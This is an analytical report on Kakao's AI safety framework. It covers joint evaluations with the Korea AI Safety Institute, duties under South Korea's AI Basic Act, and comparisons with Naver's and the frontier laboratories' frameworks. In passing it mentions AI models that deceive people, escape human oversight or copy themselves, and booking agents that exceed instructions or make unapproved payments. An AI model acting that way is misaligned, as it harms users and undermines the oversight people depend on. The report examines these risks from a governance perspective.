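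| Size class | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The lead over Gemma is small but probably not due to chance. If each entry were a simple pass or fail, the sampling error on 9,560 entries would be about 0.005. A greater concern is that Kakao helped build the test, chose the rival models and ran everything on its own platform. It also knew AssurAI before other developers did. An AI judge can also be systematically biased, for instance toward a certain style of refusal, and using many entries does not remove that bias.

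A score of 0.70 is also weak evidence that a model is safe enough to release, because it ranks Kanana-2 against two competitors, both of which could be poor. Kakao put the models on Hugging Face on 28 July, three weeks before it announced the results. Kim described the exercise as checking safety in advance. Kakao plans to routinely test models before making them public, and it wants to extend the tests to agents and to models that handle images and sound.

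### Joint evaluations with the Korea AI Safety Institute

An outside examiner is the obvious remedy when a company assesses its own models. South Korea has had one since November 2024, the state-backed Korea AI Safety Institute. Its remit is wider than AssurAI's. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives as examples models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, escape human oversight or copy themselves without permission.

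Kakao has an agreement with the institute for joint evaluations of its AI services and technology, and at least one set of results is public. On 29 December 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT published the country's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models dated from 2024, so they were a modest standard for comparison. The institute worked on the evaluation with TTA, Kakao's partner on AssurAI.

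The institute had examined 42 models by April 2026, but released only their names and the subjects tested. The news site ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that Kanana was the exception, and that the institute's director, Kim Myung-ju, now intended to publish nearly everything unless the company concerned refused. Kakao could therefore still keep a bad result private. In October Kakao said that the joint evaluations were continuing, but it does not appear to have published any later scores.

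Money Today (2026) reports that the ministry cited the Kanana results as evidence that South Korea leads in publishing evaluations of models already on the market. The ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce pre-release checks.

Kim Myung-ju also sits on the outside panel that advises Kakao's ethics subcommittee. Financial News published a photograph of him with the other advisers and three Kakao managers on 2 October 2026, when they drew up the company's new principles. The panel was formed in the summer of 2026, so his place on it cannot have affected the December 2025 evaluation, but it does affect how far readers can rely on later ones. He heads the institute that evaluates Kakao's models and now helps write the policies behind them, so a poor result could reflect on his own advice. There is no sign that he has favoured Kakao, but the institute would be a more convincing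 check if he left the panel or took no part in evaluating the company.

### ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk

All of these tests concern models that Kakao trained, but KakaoTalk also offers access to an OpenAI model. Kakao and OpenAI announced a partnership in February 2025, under which Kakao would use OpenAI's models alongside its own and the two companies would develop products together. The main result for the public is ChatGPT for Kakao, which launched inside KakaoTalk in October 2025 and can connect to Kakao services such as maps and music. It was still part of Kakao's plans in July 2026, when Kakao tagged its announcement of a KakaoTalk update with the product's name.

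OpenAI trains the model and decides when it refuses a request, while Kakao decides how ChatGPT appears in KakaoTalk and which Kakao services it can reach. Users' questions have to go to OpenAI's model, so Kakao cannot protect that data by itself. Kakao's descriptions of Kakao ASI do not appear to include separate rules for outside models or to explain who is responsible for a harmful reply.

The framework's design nevertheless suggests which parts could apply. The table is an inference from how each part works, not an account of what Kakao does:

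| Part of the framework | Could Kakao apply it to OpenAI's model? |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model after a high risk rating | No, only OpenAI can change the model |
| Benchmarks and red-teaming | Yes, since both work by sending prompts and judging the answers |
| Guardrail models | Yes, if the messages pass through Kakao's systems, because the filters do not depend on which model wrote the text |
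| Service review and checklist | Yes, since they cover the product as well as the model |
| Limits on an agent's permissions | Yes, for access to Kakao's own services |
| Refusing release | Partly, since Kakao can withhold or remove the feature but cannot stop OpenAI from updating the model |

Updates are the most awkward case because the risk management cycle depends on Kakao knowing when a system changes. If OpenAI changes the model behind the feature, Kakao needs notice and time to repeat its tests, which it would have to secure by contract.

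The Korea AI Safety Institute signed its own agreement with OpenAI on 17 June 2026, under which the two will share methods for evaluating high-risk uses. ZDNet Korea reports that they also plan to test OpenAI's models jointly for safety and false statements, using the institute's Korean data. Kakao could learn from those tests how the models behave in Korean, but not how ChatGPT behaves once it has access to Kakao's services.

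## Korean law, Naver's framework and the frontier laboratories' frameworks

Kakao wrote Kakao ASI itself and can change it at will, but it must comply with the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act and passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls South Korea the second country to enact a comprehensive AI law, after the European Union.

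### What the AI Basic Act requires

The main duties concern transparency, high-impact AI and very large models. The article numbers below follow the official English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026).

| Duty | What it covers | What a company must do | Does it plausibly reach Kakao? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 31) | Generative AI and high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that a service uses AI, label generated output, and make clear when realistic images, sound or video are artificial | Yes, for Kanana and other generative features |
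| High-impact AI (Articles 33 to 35) | Systems in listed areas that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Check whether a system qualifies, manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, keep a person in charge and keep records | Mainly through affiliates in lending and transport |
| Safety (Article 32) | Very large models | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and monitor safety incidents | Not for Kakao's small models |

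The transparency duties are the part of the Act that matters most to Kakao. The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer services using it, and Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, notes that one company can be both. Kakao is both when it puts one of its own Kanana models into KakaoTalk. In ChatGPT for Kakao, OpenAI supplies the model and Kakao supplies the messenger, so it is less clear which company must inform users.

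The high-impact duties depend on what a system is for. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) lists ten areas and lets the government add more by decree. The ten include energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, loan assessment, transport, public administration and the assessment of school pupils. A system in one of these areas counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights.

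An AI system that decides loan applications at the group's bank would very probably qualify. Kakao Mobility's taxi dispatch is harder to classify, because the Act refers to the "major operations and management" of transport systems, and it is debatable whether choosing a driver for a passenger counts. A Kanana assistant that chats or books restaurants does not fit any listed area.

The safety duty for large models looks a lot like Kakao's own cycle of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, but Kakao's small models are far below the threshold. According to Digital Today, a model has to meet all of these conditions:

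- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could affect people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously

A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the distance. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. If Kakao trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the total would be:

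6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^23 operations

That is about 1/280 of the threshold. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would still reach less than 4% of it. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model yet met the standard, although the government expected some to meet it soon. The EU's equivalent threshold is one-tenth as high. OpenAI's models are much more likely than Kakao's to cross the Korean line, and the duty would then presumably fall on OpenAI as the developer.

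### Fines and the grace period

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$21,000. Kakao's group took in that much every two minutes or so in 2024. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the grounds for a fine:

- failing to tell users about the use of AI
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, which applies to foreign companies
- disobeying a corrective order or refusing a government inspection

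Failing to label AI output is not on the list, so a company that leaves its generated images unmarked seems to risk a fine only if the Ministry of Science and ICT orders it to correct the problem and it does not comply. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Suspending a service that is part of KakaoTalk would cost Kakao far more than 30 million won.

The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from the start of 2026, except in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim says the deferral also covers corrective orders. Ordinary fines would therefore come in 2027 at the earliest.

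### Kakao's transparency guideline and SynthID

According to 박, Kakao prepared for the Act by distributing its AI transparency guideline to staff. The guideline emphasises advance notice and labelling, which are the core of Article 31. Kakao's transparency principle allows the company to limit explanations that would impair its competitiveness, but Kakao cannot use that exception to avoid a notice that the law requires.

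Kakao has also adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. SynthID slightly changes an image or the frames of a video in ways that software can detect but people cannot see. Google DeepMind designed it to survive ordinary editing such as cropping and compression.

Since September 2026, Kakao has applied it to the Kanana template, a feature that turns photographs exchanged in KakaoTalk into AI video. This is a sensible place to start because the photographs will often show real people and users can easily forward the videos. If a clip circulates as genuine footage, someone with the detector can check where it came from.

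An invisible mark is less useful to someone who receives the clip in a chat and has no reason to check it. The Act requires a notice or label that users can clearly recognise for realistic artificial video, so the watermark alone is unlikely to be enough. 박 does not mention a visible label on the template's videos. The watermark also covers only one feature, and most of an assistant's output is text, which is much harder to watermark reliably.

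### The pledges at the Seoul summit

Companies made two separate sets of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and Kakao joined only the less demanding one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the stricter set, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May. Sixteen organisations signed it, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Kakao did not, so the pledge on safe AI that Kakao joined at the summit was evidently the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

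The commitments are voluntary but fairly specific. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain them with concrete examples
- say in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
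- refuse to develop or release a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold
- explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking all this

Kakao ASI contains something similar to the fourth promise, since Kakao releases a model only when its risk is moderate or lower. It has no public equivalent of the second promise. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but nobody outside Kakao can do this because Kakao has not published where high risk begins.

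Kakao had a reasonable but incomplete excuse for not signing. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Kakao's small models are far below that level. But Samsung and Naver signed, and neither was among the world's leading developers of such models.

### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search portal, is the company most similar to Kakao in business and size. It published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and four months before Kakao announced Kakao ASI. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) is short and covers two dangers. One is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

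To address the risk of loss of control, Naver aims to evaluate its frontier systems every three months, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold since the last evaluation. Performance is hard to reduce to one number, so Naver accepts the amount of computing used in training as an indicator. For example, if a model took 10^24 operations to train, a successor that took 6 × 10^24 would need an evaluation at once, even if the last one was a month old.

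This rule sets when Naver must test, but not what result would be unacceptable. It is still more than Kakao has published, because an outsider who knew the dates of Naver's evaluations could check whether Naver had kept to the schedule.

For misuse, Naver uses a matrix that combines a system's purpose with its need for safeguards:

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
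| General | Release and monitor | Withhold until further safeguards are in place |
| Special, such as work on biochemical materials | Open only to authorised users | Do not release |

Naver's matrix has the same weakness as Kakao's risk grades. Naver does not define a high need for safeguards, so two reviewers could put the same system in different columns. Naver's treatment of special-purpose systems is clearer than anything in Kakao's summaries because it includes restricted access as an option between release and refusal.

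At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision about risks, while at Kakao the chief executive does. Before a risk reaches Naver's board or the committee, teams discuss it in a body called the Future AI Center, and a working group decides whether to take it further. Directors are less involved than a chief executive in launching products, though they are not independent of the company's commercial interests either.

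### Naver's version 2.0

Naver presented a revised framework, ASF 2.0, on 8 July 2026. It shifts the focus from what a model can do and how dangerous it is to the services people use. Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, said the change was made because the problem had grown from making one model safe to designing and running services that combine several models and serve tens of millions of people (박, 2026, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*). Naver also cited the AI Basic Act.

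Under the new version, Naver classifies a service's possible risks using a list of 110 items, according to 유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*. It then estimates their impact from the area and scale of use. After release, it keeps checking the service through further tests and user feedback. Naver applies these steps to each launch through a company-wide procedure, CHEC 2.0. It used the procedure from design to release for AI Tab, an AI service introduced in June 2026.

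Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) explains that the same model carries different risks in search, shopping and weather. A wrong rain forecast is usually a nuisance, but a shopping agent that misreads a request can waste a user's money. Kakao ASI 2.0 has five risks and twelve detailed ones, far fewer than Naver's 110, but it isn't necessarily less thorough, because one broad risk on Kakao's list could cover ten narrow ones on Naver's.

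According to *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026), Naver published an *AI Safety Progress Report* in September 2026 with examples of its framework applied to actual services. Edaily's headline mentions 10,000 checks. The report is Naver's own account, and the number of checks is hard to interpret without the number of failures. Kakao does not appear to have published comparable examples for its own framework.

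### The frontier laboratories' frameworks

The frameworks of the frontier laboratories Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal mainly with catastrophic harm. Each names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets capability thresholds at which the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, whereas Kakao grades the risk that remains after testing and controls.

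The table covers the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often. "Not found" means Kakao does not appear to have published anything on the point.

| | Kakao | Naver | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
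|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Summaries; full text not found | Full text of the 2024 version | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Severe risks named | Not found, beyond a broad "model autonomy" category | Human disempowerment, biochemical weapons | Include biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research | Biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
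| Capability thresholds | Not found | A sixfold rise triggers a test, but sets no limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule for withholding release | Yes, if risk is high; definition of "high" not found | Yes, by matrix | Yes, but weakened | Yes, but weakened | Yes, but weakened |
| Who decides | Chief executive, after the ERM committee | Board or its risk committee | Chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
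| Outside review | Joint tests with the Korea AI Safety Institute | Some outside checks | Outside tests before release | Outside tests | Outside tests |
| Published results | Scores for some models; results of service reviews not found | Progress report with cases | Test reports for major models | Test reports for major models | Test reports for major models |

For a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, seven experts graded nine companies on public documents and a survey (이, 2026, *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점*). Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The experts' main complaint was that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to stop development when a model came close to a red line. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its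 requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Kakao and Naver were not among the nine companies graded. The results show that a company can publish a detailed framework and still have a mediocre safety record. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, concluded that voluntary promises had never been enough.

The frontier laboratories may soon have common standards. According to *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (김, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body in September 2026, provisionally called SAFA, to discuss how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. They hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its standards may be of limited use to Kakao because the companies are designing them for models much larger than Kakao's.

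### Two readings of Kakao's approach

One reading of the comparison is that Kakao ASI lacks limits that anyone can test. Kakao has promised not to release a high-risk model, but outsiders might not notice if it broke that promise. Naver's example counts against Kakao because Naver, a Korean internet company with similar products, published its framework's full text, a testing schedule and a release matrix. Agents strengthen the criticism, because Kakao plans to let AI make bookings inside a messenger used by almost the whole country but has not said how often such an agent may exceed its instructions before Kakao withholds it.

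The other reading is that Kakao has sensibly built its framework around services. A model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to cause a loss of control, and it would probably never reach a threshold for biological weapons. The harms to expect in KakaoTalk are more ordinary ones, such as leaked private messages, bad advice, unwanted payments, or a teenager becoming too attached to an assistant. These depend heavily on how Kakao designs the product, and a capability test on the model alone would miss many of them. Naver's shift in 2026 from severe model risks towards services is good evidence for this view.

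The second reading is convincing about which risks Kakao should focus on, but it does not justify the lack of measurable limits. Kakao could set such limits for a service without copying a frontier laboratory. For example, it could require that fewer than one in 1,000 bookings made by a booking agent involve an unapproved payment. If testers ran 3,000 realistic bookings and saw no such payment, Kakao could be about 95% confident that the agent met the limit. An agent that met it could still make up to 1,000 unapproved payments a month if it handled a million bookings, so Kakao might well want a stricter limit. Publishing the limit would reveal very little about how the agent works.

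The size of Kakao's own models is also only a partial defence, because KakaoTalk users can already reach OpenAI's far more capable models. OpenAI's framework covers severe risks from those models, but OpenAI does not control everything that happens once a model can use Kakao's services. Kakao would also need to reconsider severe risks if it trained much larger models.
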